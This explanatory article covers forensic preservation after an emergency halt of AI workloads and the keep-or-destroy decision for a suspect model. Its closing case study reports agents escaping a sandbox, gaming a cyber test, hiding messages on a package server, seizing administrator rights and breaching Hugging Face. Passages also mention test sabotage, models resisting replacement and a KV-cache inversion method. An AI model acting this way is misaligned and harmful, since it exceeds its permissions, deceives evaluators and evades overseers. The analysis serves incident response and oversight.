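# Preserving checkpoints and system state as evidence after an emergency halt of an AI workload

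## What a stopped AI workload leaves behind

An AI workload is a computing job that trains or runs an AI model, usually on many servers at once. Operators sometimes have to stop one immediately. A training run may be producing a model that deceives its testers, or a group of AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) may have entered computers without permission. The instruction to stop immediately is called a halt order. Investigators have only the evidence that survives the halt. Much of it is ordinary computer evidence, such as log files and disks, but it can also include the model itself, which investigators can run again if somebody saved it.

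A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. AI workloads run on GPUs, processors with their own fast memory. A cluster joins hundreds or thousands of GPU servers, and a program called a scheduler assigns and stops jobs on them. Slurm is a common scheduler for training. Kubernetes, often used to run agents, manages containers, which are packaged programs that each have their own file system. Data held only in GPU memory or a server's main memory is called volatile state, and it disappears when the process ends or the power fails. What survives a halt therefore depends on what the software had already written elsewhere and how the operator stopped it.

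### The state of a training run

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the system draws a batch of examples, measures the model's error on them and adjusts the weights slightly. At intervals it saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that moment, usually with the data needed to resume the run.

NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel*, the manual for a training toolkit, lists the contents of a checkpoint directory. One folder holds the weights, and another holds the optimizer state, which is the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. The widely used Adam algorithm keeps two, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Each parallel worker has separate files that record its position in the data and the state of its random number generator. Smaller files hold the configuration, the schedule and the error scores. In large runs,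 each GPU has only a slice, or shard, of the weights and optimizer state and writes that shard itself, so a checkpoint that lacks one server's shards is incomplete.

The weights let an investigator run the model and watch how it behaves, but they do not show how it came to behave that way. A series of earlier checkpoints can narrow down when a behavior first appeared. With the other files, an investigator can also resume training from a checkpoint saved before the trouble, using the same data in the same order, to see whether the same behavior develops. Without the optimizer state and random seeds, the new run will only resemble the original. Even with them, it may not match exactly, because GPU arithmetic can vary slightly between runs. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own scored attempts, an investigator needs those attempts and their scores as well as the position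 in the data, because the model generated much of the data during training.

Code and configuration usually sit in version control and last for years. But the copy that ran may include edits nobody committed, so the copy on the cluster is worth saving too.

Two ordinary settings can cause checkpoints to be lost. NVIDIA's toolkit keeps every checkpoint by default, but users short of disk space can set it to keep only the two most recent, for example, plus any protected by a pointer such as "best so far". A run that continues for a few hours after trouble begins could then delete the last checkpoint saved before the trouble. NVIDIA also warns that files inside a Docker container disappear when the container exits, unless the user has connected the checkpoint folder to a disk outside the container.

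### The state of running agents

An AI agent's weights do not normally change while it works. They are a copy of a file that exists elsewhere, and the investigator has to identify which one. The unique evidence is the record of what the agent did.

The transcript records the sequence of an agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and results, and is the most direct source on what the agent did and the reasons it gave. It exists only if the surrounding software saved it, and its final entries, often the most important, may still be in memory when the workload is stopped. The container's disk holds files the agent made or fetched, such as scripts, downloaded data and notes for later steps. Tool logs and network logs separately record the agent's commands and connections. If these logs are on machines the agent could not reach, investigators can use them to check the transcript, which may show that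 an agent launched a script but not everything the script did.

The key-value cache, or KV cache, has no counterpart in older digital forensics. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses to produce later tokens. Serving software stores them in the cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache is thus the model's working context in numerical form, and *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who has both the cache and the weights can turn it back into text.

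Their most general method is to search for the text one token at a time. The attacker runs candidate tokens for the first unknown position through a local copy of the model and measures how far each resulting cache entry is from the stolen one. If a token's distance is more than three standard deviations below its batch's average, the attacker accepts it as the match, adds it to the recovered text, and moves to the next position. The search is fast because the attacker tries the model's most likely predictions first. A more direct method, solving the equations backwards, fails on most current models because their designs compress the keys and values, which leaves no unique solution.

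The search that Luo and colleagues described in their work on privacy would also help an investigator whose transcript is missing or suspect. It needs the right weights, which is a reason to save them with the KV cache. Some newer models also carry a recurrent state, a compact running summary, from one turn to the next. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites an experiment that paired one conversation's KV cache with another's recurrent state and found that the recurrent state determined language and persona. For such a model, the KV cache alone would be an incomplete record.

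The cache on the GPU is lost when the process ends, and often sooner, because the software reuses the space. But Luo and colleagues point out that large services move caches to other memory or to storage pools, usually without encrypting them. A copy may therefore survive the halt on a machine that nobody thought to search.

Main memory can also hold readable text. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) put a new random identifier into each prompt and searched the server process's memory after the model had replied. They recovered prompts in several forms. Wiping routines reduced what remained but did not eliminate it, and some applications also wrote prompts to disk as plain text. The study tested consumer programs on single machines, so its findings are only suggestive for a data center. This memory also does not reliably survive the end of the process.

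GPU memory can also help identify which model was running. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that reads weights out of a shared GPU and compares simple statistics for each layer (the mean, the spread, the share of zeros) with those of known models. The match to the right model family was above 0.99, where 1 is identical. But a chat version and another fine-tuned version of Llama 2 scored the same as the original, so these statistics can identify a model's family but not the specific checkpoint. To identify the checkpoint, an investigator needs the weights themselves or a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes.

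### The order of volatility on a GPU cluster

Digital forensics has a standard rule for evidence that decays at different speeds. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, a document better known as RFC 3227, advise collecting the most short-lived items first. Their example order has seven levels:

1. processor registers and cache
2. main memory, with the tables of running processes and network routes
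3. temporary file systems
4. disk
5. remote logs and monitoring data
6. physical configuration and network layout
7. archival media

SWGDE, a working group on digital evidence, likewise advises examiners to plan the order of collection around volatility.

On a GPU cluster, the first level can't be captured in practice, because registers change far faster than anyone can copy them. The second level is enormous. It includes the GPU memory of every server, which holds the current weights, optimizer shards, unfinished calculations and KV cache, and also main memory, where a checkpoint may be waiting to be written to disk. Temporary file systems come next, and on some clusters they last no longer than memory. SchedMD's *Namespace Plugins* describes an option that gives each Slurm job private temporary folders and deletes their contents when the job ends.

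The 2002 order for collecting evidence needs a correction at its lower levels, because clusters delete durable data on a timer. By default, the job scheduler Slurm makes a finished job's record eligible for removal from the controller's memory after 300 seconds, and a site without an accounting database or completion log may lose it for good. Checkpoint rotation works the same way. An operator who spends an hour copying GPU memory first could lose job records and checkpoints in the meantime. Switching off automatic deletion takes little time and should probably come before any copying.

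Brezinski and Killalea also advise against shutting a machine down before collection is complete, because the contents of memory would be lost and an intruder may have altered the shutdown scripts to destroy evidence. Disconnecting the machine from the network may also set off "deadman switches", programs that wipe evidence when they lose their connection. An emergency halt deliberately goes against the advice on shutdown, because ending the harm takes priority over collecting evidence about it. How much evidence is lost depends on the kind of stop.

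### Graceful stop, forced kill and power cut

In a graceful stop, the scheduler signals the job and gives it time to save. According to CoreWeave, a cloud provider whose customers run Slurm, an ordinary cancel command makes Slurm send SIGCONT, which wakes any paused process, and then SIGTERM, which asks the job to shut down. Slurm then waits, by default for 30 seconds, before sending SIGKILL, which no program can catch or delay. Kubernetes, according to its maintainers, stops containers in a similar way, sending a TERM signal, allowing a default grace period of 30 seconds, and then sending KILL.

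The training program has to save its state during the interval. The Kempner Institute's *SLURM preemption* describes code in which the signal only sets a flag. The program finishes its current step, checks the flag, saves an emergency checkpoint, waits for the write to finish and exits. Exiting mid-step could leave the GPUs' exchange of data in an inconsistent state. NVIDIA's toolkit also shares the flag among all workers so they all save at the same step.

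When a training run can save a checkpoint after the stop signal, very little is lost. The operator gets a full checkpoint from within about one step of the signal, but loses half-finished calculations and the contents of memory. Agents lose more. Their software can finish writing transcripts and logs, but the KV cache is lost unless somebody has built a way to save it.

An emergency save may often fail. Slurm's 30-second deadline can be too short to save a large model. Slurm users can request an earlier warning, but CoreWeave notes that this warning counts back from the job's time limit, so a job that an operator cancels by hand still gets only 30 seconds. The Kempner Institute therefore recommends stopping a run by hand with a different signal, SIGUSR1, which triggers the same save without Slurm's deadline. The institute's own forced-exit timer then allows ten minutes. If communication between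 GPUs has hung, the program never reaches the point where it checks the flag that triggers the save. A forced exit during the save can leave no emergency checkpoint, and a crash during a save can leave the pointer to the "latest" checkpoint out of date.

The two guides conflict on whether srun, the Slurm program that launches a job's processes, passes SIGTERM on to them unchanged. CoreWeave warns that srun passes it on as SIGKILL, while the Kempner Institute's sample script relies on srun leaving it unchanged. If CoreWeave is right, that script could turn an intended graceful stop into a forced kill, so it is worth testing this on the actual cluster before an emergency.

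A graceful stop also keeps the suspect workload running a little longer and relies on its code to save the evidence. This hardly matters for a training run with a technical fault, but with agents that may have altered their own environment, it is the danger Brezinski and Killalea saw in shutdown scripts. As an intermediate option, Slurm can suspend a job by sending SIGTSTP and, two seconds later by default, SIGSTOP, which freezes the processes. According to SchedMD, a suspended job still occupies memory on the servers it was running on, so its volatile state can still be copied. Work already queued on a GPU may still finish.

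A forced kill sends SIGKILL immediately, so the process ends without a chance to save, and its GPU memory, KV cache and unwritten log lines are lost. The most recent training state is the last periodic checkpoint. The server stays up, so its system logs, network tables and any data the program had already handed to the operating system for writing survive. CoreWeave notes that the experiment tracker Weights & Biases labels a killed run "crashed", the same label it gives a real failure. Unless somebody records the time and reason for the halt, later readers may not be able to tell a deliberate halt from a failure.

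In Kubernetes, a forced deletion removes the workload's record at once, without waiting for confirmation that anything has stopped. The Kubernetes maintainers warn that the workload may continue to run indefinitely, so an operator could lose track of the agents without having halted them.

A power cut erases everything in memory on the affected servers, including data on its way to disk, and can leave files half written. Disks and remote logs remain. Its one advantage for evidence is that no shutdown script runs on those machines. But the scheduler may treat the outage as a hardware failure. Under SchedMD's defaults, Slurm may put a batch job back in the queue after a server fails, and it empties any existing output file of the same name when a job starts. The halted workload could then restart on other servers and erase its own log. Disabling automatic restart is part of any halt, whatever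 the method.

### Checking the inventory

*FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the evidence that AI systems produce, grouped into seven stages from governance to use. It also lists most of the items above and adds several that are easy to forget because they lie outside the halted machines: the base model from which a fine-tuned one began, the training data and the programs that prepared it, test and audit results, backups, and usage and billing logs. Billing logs may be the only evidence left when investigators cannot reach the model.

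The catalogue does not name optimizer state, random seeds or GPU memory, and it lists caches only in general terms. Staeves and colleagues also left out decommissioning, the stage that would cover deletion logs and certificates of destruction. They tested the catalogue on one case, the US investigation of an Uber self-driving car, where most of the evidence was policies and procedures. The omission of GPU state is therefore weak evidence that such state is unimportant.

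They also judge that existing techniques can show what an AI system did, using transcripts and logs, but that explaining why a model behaves as it does requires new methods. They would often examine the model itself only as a last resort. That order is sensible for analysis but a poor guide to what to save first, because weights that exist only in GPU memory can be lost before the new methods mature.

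The lifetimes below assume common default settings and no special effort to save anything.

| Item | Where it sits | How soon it vanishes | What it can help answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-finished calculations | GPU memory | Within a step, or when the process ends | What the system was computing at the halt |
| KV cache and recurrent state | GPU memory; sometimes other memory or storage | When the process ends or the software reuses the space; moved copies may last longer | What text the model had in its context |
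| Process memory and live connections | Main memory | Process memory at a kill; the rest at a power cut | Recent prompts, running programs, contacts with other machines |
| Temporary files | Temporary folders on each server | Often when the job ends | Intermediate scripts and data |
| Container disk | The server running the container | When the container exits or the system removes it | What an agent made, fetched or changed |
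| Current weights and optimizer state | GPU memory until the next checkpoint | When the process ends, unless a graceful stop saves them | How the model behaved at the halt; exact resumption |
| Random state and position in the data | Main memory; copied into checkpoints | When the process ends, back to the last checkpoint | Which examples came next; whether a rerun repeats the behavior |
| Scheduler's job record | Controller memory; accounting database if the site has one | From 300 seconds after the job finishes in Slurm's memory | Which servers ran the job, and when it stopped |
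| Earlier checkpoints | Shared storage | At the next rotation, if the operator limits their number | When a behavior first appeared |
| Transcripts | Log storage | Last entries at a kill; the rest by retention policy | What an agent did and the reasons it gave |
| Tool, network and billing logs | Other machines, sometimes other companies | By retention policy | Whether the transcript is complete; who else was affected |
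| Code, configuration, base model and training data | Version control and shared storage | Slowly, except for unrecorded edits | How the developers built the system and what it could reach |
| Test results, audits and backups | Company records and archives | Slowly | What the operator knew beforehand |

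## Arguments for keeping a suspect model and for destroying it

After stopping a workload and listing what survives, an operator has to decide what to do with it. The logs, weights and optimizer state carry different risks and help investigators answer different questions, so there are more choices than keeping or deleting the model. Five options cover most of the range, and all except complete destruction involve keeping the logs and hashes.

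| Option | What investigators can still do | What a thief could take |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy everything | Question staff; read records that other companies hold | Only copies the operator missed |
| Keep logs and hashes only | Reconstruct events; recognize an exact copy of the model if one turns up | Passwords and personal data in the logs |
| Keep weights without optimizer state | Also run, test and retrain the model | Also a working model |
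| Keep everything sealed: encrypted, offline, and opened only when several people agree | Also resume training exactly, once the keyholders agree | Everything, but only by defeating the seal |
| Leave everything in working storage | The same, without delay | Everything, with an ordinary staff account |

Dropping the optimizer state saves a lot of space but adds little safety, because a thief can run and retrain a model from the weights alone. Working storage is the most convenient place for investigators but probably the worst for evidence, because routine cleanup can delete files there and anyone with access can change them. So the important decisions are whether to keep the weights and, if so, whether to seal them.

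### The case for destruction

The risk of theft is the most serious reason to destroy a suspect model. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of a few GPUs can run the result. He puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes a RAND study's warning that a thief might use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost. Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that protection against the most capable states could take many years to build. An operator that has just lost control of a workload also has less reason than usual to trust its own security.

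Destroying the suspect copy removes this risk only if no similar copy exists. If the agents were running a released model, the same weights are on many other servers, and erasing them from the halted machines protects nobody. In a training run, a checkpoint from an hour earlier is nearly as useful to a thief as the last one. To reduce the risk much, the operator would have to erase every recent checkpoint and abandon the run. Even then, the operator would have some trouble proving that it had destroyed the model. Barnett points out that ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on many chips, and he calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. He is mainly concerned with one government proving deletion to a rival, which is much harder than an honest company erasing its own disks.

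The owner could also decide to bring the model back after a change of management, a competitor's release or a shortage of money, especially if the model is very capable. Barnett notes that a developer would find it much easier than an outsider to extract weights from secure hardware. Operators can reduce this risk by dividing the keys among several people, but a company's whole leadership can still agree to unlock the model, so a keyholder outside the company would help more than stronger encryption. Deletion would delay a determined owner by only about the length of one training run, because the company still has its code and data and can train a similar model again.

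The saved state may be dangerous for reasons unrelated to the model. If agents broke into other systems, the agents' disks may hold passwords, access tokens, attack code and files copied from victims. Much of this danger can be removed without destroying anything. Once the victims cancel a stolen password, the saved copy is harmless and still shows which accounts the agents reached. Attack code becomes much less dangerous once the software's maker fixes the flaw, though unpatched machines stay exposed. Copied files such as medical records remain sensitive, but the operator can seal them separately, or return them to the victim and keep only hashes. Separating out dangerous material works for disks but poorly for memory images, where secrets are scattered through terabytes of data.

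Privacy is an argument against keeping the evidence, even when nothing has been stolen. Logs and memory contain the words of users who had no part in the incident, and Luo and colleagues showed that an attacker with the weights can turn a saved KV cache back into text. A model can also memorize some of the personal data it was trained on. These are good reasons to copy only the affected servers, limit who may read the copies and set a date for deleting them. The privacy case for deleting the weights is weaker, because they usually reveal less about particular users than the transcripts do.

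### The case for keeping

Logs can show that an agent opened a connection or that a training run began to go wrong at a certain step. To find out why, investigators usually have to change something and see whether the behavior changes too, which requires the model. For example, they might remove one sentence from its instructions and run it again. If they have the optimizer state, they can also retrain from an earlier checkpoint with one element of the training left out. Skeptics can reply that such experiments may settle nothing, since a model may behave differently the second time. This is a fair criticism of current methods, but investigators will still need a saved model to use better ones.

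Keeping the model also helps outsiders hold the operator to account. The operator chose what to log, wrote the first account of the incident and may be at fault. If it destroys the model, outsiders have to take much of that account on trust, and even a deletion purely for safety will look like concealment. Transcripts and network logs will often be enough to establish what happened and who was responsible, particularly if other companies hold some of them. The model matters most when the dispute is about what the operator should have known, such as whether a standard test before release would have revealed the behavior. An outside examiner can run that test on the saved weights.

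A saved model is also useful for testing a repair. Suppose a retrained model passes every safety test. That result means very little if the faulty version would have passed too, and the only direct way to find out is to run the tests on the faulty version. Developers could try to build a substitute with the same fault, but they can't be sure they have reproduced a fault they don't yet understand.

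Sometimes the suspect model did not cause the incident. An attacker may have planted instructions in a web page that the agent read, an engineer may have given it the wrong permissions, or its actions may have been logged under the wrong model. An operator that destroys the model on suspicion may throw away an expensive system and leave the real cause in place. Good behavior in later tests does not prove that the model was not at fault, because some models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. Investigators therefore need evidence of another cause. If they suspect a planted instruction, they can check whether the saved model misbehaves when the instruction is present and stops when they remove it.

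### How far the asymmetry goes

The strongest general argument for keeping a suspect model is that destroying it is irreversible. In the first hours after a halt, nobody knows how useful the evidence will be or how dangerous the model is. An operator that keeps the model has time to find out and can still destroy it later.

But theft is just as permanent as deletion. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, which includes covert theft as well as publication, "almost impossible" to reverse in his table of ways that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. An operator that delays deletion therefore risks one permanent loss to avoid another, and waiting makes sense only while what it is still learning from the model outweighs the added risk of theft. If, for illustration, a sealed copy had a 1% chance of theft each year, the chance over ten years would be almost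 10%. An operator might accept that annual risk for a six-month investigation but not for an archive that nobody opens.

Deleting the model later also becomes harder each time investigators copy it for an outside laboratory, because every copy must be found and erased. The asymmetry between keeping and deleting justifies storing a sealed copy, with few duplicates and a date for reviewing the decision, but not leaving the model in working storage, where theft is easier and the evidence can change.

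### A rule for deciding

The operator can put these considerations into one comparison. It should keep the model if

V > p × H + S

where V is the value of the evidence, p is the probability that keeping the model leads to misuse, H is the harm the misuse would cause, and S is the cost of storage. All four refer to the same period, such as a year.

V includes only what the model adds to the logs, because the operator can keep the logs either way. The probability p is only the extra chance of misuse that comes from keeping this copy. For a released model that already runs on thousands of servers, p is close to zero, so the rule nearly always favors keeping the copy.

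Suppose a company halts a training run because the model has been sabotaging its own tests. The numbers here are invented. The company thinks there is a 10% chance that the weights will reveal a cause that the logs would not, and that fixing it would prevent $200 million of damage. The expected benefit of keeping the model is therefore $20 million. A thief could do $5 billion of harm with the model, and the chance of theft from sealed storage is 0.1% in the first year, so the expected harm is $5 million. Storage and guarding cost another $200,000. The total expected cost is $5.2 million, well below the $20 million benefit, so the company should keep the model.

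If the model were kept in working storage, with a 1% chance of theft, the expected harm would be $50 million, so the company should not keep it there. If investigators have learned most of what they can after a year and the remaining evidence is worth $3 million, the sealed copy is no longer worth its $5.2 million annual cost, and the company should destroy it.

Nobody can measure a theft probability of 0.1%, so calculating the break-even point is often more useful. With the figures above, sealed storage is worthwhile if the chance of theft is below about 0.4% a year, and the security team can say whether it believes it can keep the risk below that level. This doesn't help with the most dangerous models. If the possible harm were $5 trillion instead of $5 billion, the break-even chance would be about four in a million, and no security team could honestly vouch for such a number. The rule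 then favors destruction, provided that destroying the model would remove the danger.

The operator may also apply the rule badly because its interests differ from the public's. The evidence could lose it a lawsuit, so keeping the evidence can hurt the operator even when doing so greatly benefits the public. The harm from a theft falls mostly on other people. An operator that counts only its own gains and losses could therefore destroy a model that it ought to keep, or spend too little on guarding one. This is a reason to give someone outside the operator a say in the decision. The law may also require the operator to keep the evidence whatever the calculation shows.

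### What governments, researchers and companies have asked for

Plans for stopping dangerous AI contain little about what should happen to the model afterwards. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) includes an appendix on emergency shutdown. The appendix covers tracing a rogue AI to the hardware it runs on, preventing its spread, last-resort measures such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid, and protecting systems like stock markets from cascading failures, but not whether to keep or delete the weights. The main text lists the security of model weights among the measures needed to limit proliferation and rates its technological readiness as medium, meaning that real-world use would take significant effort. A plan that relies on a sealed copy would therefore depend on security that is not yet easy to provide. Barnett and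 colleagues also want a halt to be reversible once safety is assured. Saved checkpoints would make that easier, although the paper doesn't make this connection.

Among draft treaties, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) comes closest to imposing a duty to delete. It would have states prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a threshold, initially 10^24 floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic done in training). A ban on possession implies deletion, though the draft does not state this, and the article contains no exception for evidence. The lack of an exception could matter because Miotti also wants states to be able to stop a training run "before or immediately after" it crosses the threshold. If they stop it just after, the last checkpoint is the best evidence of what the developer was building,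 but nobody may possess or transfer it.

Later proposals put more weight on stopping the training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would also prohibit training above 10^24 operations. A government that discovers such a run would have to report it and halt it, and the run could resume only if the coalition's technical body approved. This assumes that somebody has kept the state of the run. For smaller runs under monitoring, governments would have to give the technical body checkpoints on request, including the final model. A 2026 *Summary* of the draft by MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, retains that power. The draft's article on training contains no duty to delete weights, but for AI chips the draft would require supervised destruction and a certificate to prove it. *International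 Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) also recommends pausing development when government safety institutes judge a model's risk unacceptable.

Explicit orders to delete models come from consumer protection law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can require a company to delete models it built with data it had no right to use, a remedy that lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. An early example is the 2019 order against the political data firm Cambridge Analytica, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*. The best-known case concerned Everalbum, whose photo app supplied users' pictures for face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric data, and required it to confirm the deletion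 under penalty of perjury. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, confirmed the deletion in January 2022. The FTC later reached settlements with WW International and its Kurbo subsidiary, Edmodo and Rite Aid.

These orders are meant to take away a gain. The privacy group EPIC explains that a business should not go on profiting from models built with such data, and FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", as the World Privacy Forum reported. The orders are therefore weak precedent for destroying a model because it is dangerous, but they are more useful on how to treat evidence. Everalbum could keep material it would otherwise have had to delete if a government agency asked for it or if the law required it, including under the rules on safeguarding evidence in pending litigation. It had to tell the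 FTC what it was keeping and on what legal ground, and then confirm deletion within 30 days after the duty to keep it ended. This is close to the sealed option with an end date. The FTC relied on the threat of perjury charges, which is one way for a government to enforce deletion that it cannot verify by technical means.

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating data) "as soon as practicable". The clause does not mention optimizer state, so a company could perhaps comply without keeping what it needs to resume training exactly. The Next Web linked the bill's timing to OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a research sandbox.

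Anthropic has promised to keep models for largely different reasons. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company undertook to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons for concern about retiring models:

- some models have acted badly in tests when they faced replacement
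- some users value particular models
- researchers can still learn from old models
- models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason

Of Anthropic's reasons for preserving models, keeping them available for research is closest to an investigator's. Anthropic also writes that preservation avoids "irreversibly closing any doors", which is the argument from asymmetry, since deletion can't be undone. Its concern about how models respond to being replaced may apply to suspect models too. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means but turned to harmful behavior when it had no other option. A model that expected deletion after any serious offense might have a similar motive to hide its offenses. This is a guess based on tests of a different situation, and a promise of preservation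 could help only if the model knew about it and believed it.

The commitment leaves out many of the models that an emergency halt would involve. An experimental model stopped during training has had no public release and may have had no significant internal use, so Anthropic could delete it without breaking the commitment. The commitment also does not mention optimizer state. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the policy but relayed the objection that it lasts only as long as the company, and suggested arranging for others to take over the weights if Anthropic fails. A sealed suspect model needs the same arrangement, since a bankrupt operator may be unable to pay the people who guard it.

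## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. On the same day, three outside researchers published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examines what the agents did and how they reasoned. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Together, the two reports cover most of what OpenAI saved, wiped and locked.

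The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can break into a program by using one specified flaw. Some of the test's 898 tasks seem to be impossible. OpenAI counts 198 that no model has ever solved, and agents stuck on those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They could install software from an internal package server, and they found that they could also use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Between July 11 and July 13 they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, mostly, according to Wijk and colleagues, in the hope of learning how the test was scored. About 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an already public model, with some of its safeguards switched off for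 the test.

### June 27 and July 5

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the attack. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and some agents accessing the internet against the rules. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) brought that decision to wider attention.

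That decision was about halting the workload, but an operator can copy a server's disk while the workload keeps running. OpenAI mentions no copy from that day. The delay probably made the later evidence worse, because agents had obtained administrator rights on the server the evening before and kept control of it until July 5. For almost nine days, they could have changed or deleted what the server held, including traces of their own break-in.

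Late on July 4, the agents' traffic crashed the server. While restoring it, responders found an unauthorized administrator account and plug-ins that let agents run commands. OpenAI took the server offline on July 5, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running early the next morning. This was good practice because the agents could no longer access the old disk and other researchers could continue working.

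But nobody seems to have learned enough from the old disk in time. OpenAI writes that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response at that point, although on-call staff had identified the board more than a week earlier. So the information the leaders lacked was probably in OpenAI's own incident notes, and a better copy of the server would not have supplied it. The company closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. On July 8, agents built a new message board on the new server.

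They may have done so partly because of how OpenAI had trained them. OpenAI was training the research model during the weeks when the old board and the accidental internet access existed, and it found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. Replacing the server removed the messages, but whatever the model had learned from using them was still in its weights.

### Whether the first message board survived

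The two reports seem to conflict on what happened to the old messages. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage. Wijk and colleagues, relying on a statement from OpenAI, write that the switch to a new server on July 6 "erased all messages left on that message board". According to a commentary from the Dwarkesh Podcast, OpenAI wiped the board "inadvertently".

Both accounts can be true. The new server started empty, so the messages vanished from the system that agents could reach, while the old disk sat in storage. OpenAI's timeline of the incident fits this reading, because its details show that someone had detailed records of the old server well after July 6. It dates the first file that agents wrote to the old server to 07:59 UTC on April 20 and the first message to 17:06 UTC on May 12. It also names two administrator accounts that agents created there on June 26 and gives the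 minute each was created.

The survival of a full copy is still an inference, because OpenAI could have taken some of these entries from network logs or from the agents' transcripts, which would also contain the messages the agents wrote. The April 20 entry points most strongly to a full copy. OpenAI describes it as the earliest confirmed writing on that server in 2026, which suggests that OpenAI searched the server's own records.

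If the copy exists, the outside investigators did not get to use it. They saw one transcript from before July 6, which OpenAI supplied at their request, and no message-board activity between June 26 and July 6. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps from those days, but they had no way to check this.

### Wiping and saving on July 19 and 20

The next alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. A different set of OpenAI's agents was attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They had found signing keys and code for forging credentials that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server, and had used them to become administrators again. The keys and code were evidence of the first attack, and other agents may find and use such evidence if it is left in working storage, as they did here.

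Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert. During that interval the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents altered the tool's records, but an investigator would want to rule out tampering before relying on those records. At 17:11 UTC, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs, somebody deleted containers and storage volumes that the agents had created. This removed evidence, and OpenAI's timeline does not show whether the agents or the responders did it.

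OpenAI then had to clean up and investigate at the same time. In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six containers or container groups that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages. Disabling a repository, unlike deleting it, can leave its contents on disk. OpenAI also erased the disks of the machines it knew the agents had compromised, installed clean software on them, and began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. OpenAI does not say whether anyone copied those disks before they were erased. But a copy of the package server's message board from July 20 later became one of the outside investigators' two main sources.

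The clearest benefit of saving files came from an account on an outside service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had used leaked passwords to turn the account into a public store for stolen credentials and attack code. Because leaving the files public was dangerous, OpenAI saved them and then removed them. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials in the saved files, so they contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in it had announced on July 16. Hugging Face had also found the account and the address of OpenAI's package server. Until then, the two companies had been investigating the same incident as two separate ones.

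They would probably have made the connection anyway, because Hugging Face had OpenAI's server address in its own evidence. But deleting the public files without saving them would have removed the lead that OpenAI followed that day. Saving the files before removing them took little extra effort because they were few and belonged to one account. Doing this for a whole cluster would take much longer.

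### Locking the weights

OpenAI took ten days to stop everything connected with the research model:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 19–20 | Responders stop ExploitGym runs and block new ones |
| By July 23 | Staff report that they have shut down all workloads using the model's family; OpenAI locks down the weights |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference (running the model) related to the research model, and does the same for models derived from it |
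| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more checkpoint from the family, which had been getting little use |

OpenAI does not explain the gap between July 23 and July 25. The later order covered derived models, and the earlier reports may also have missed something.

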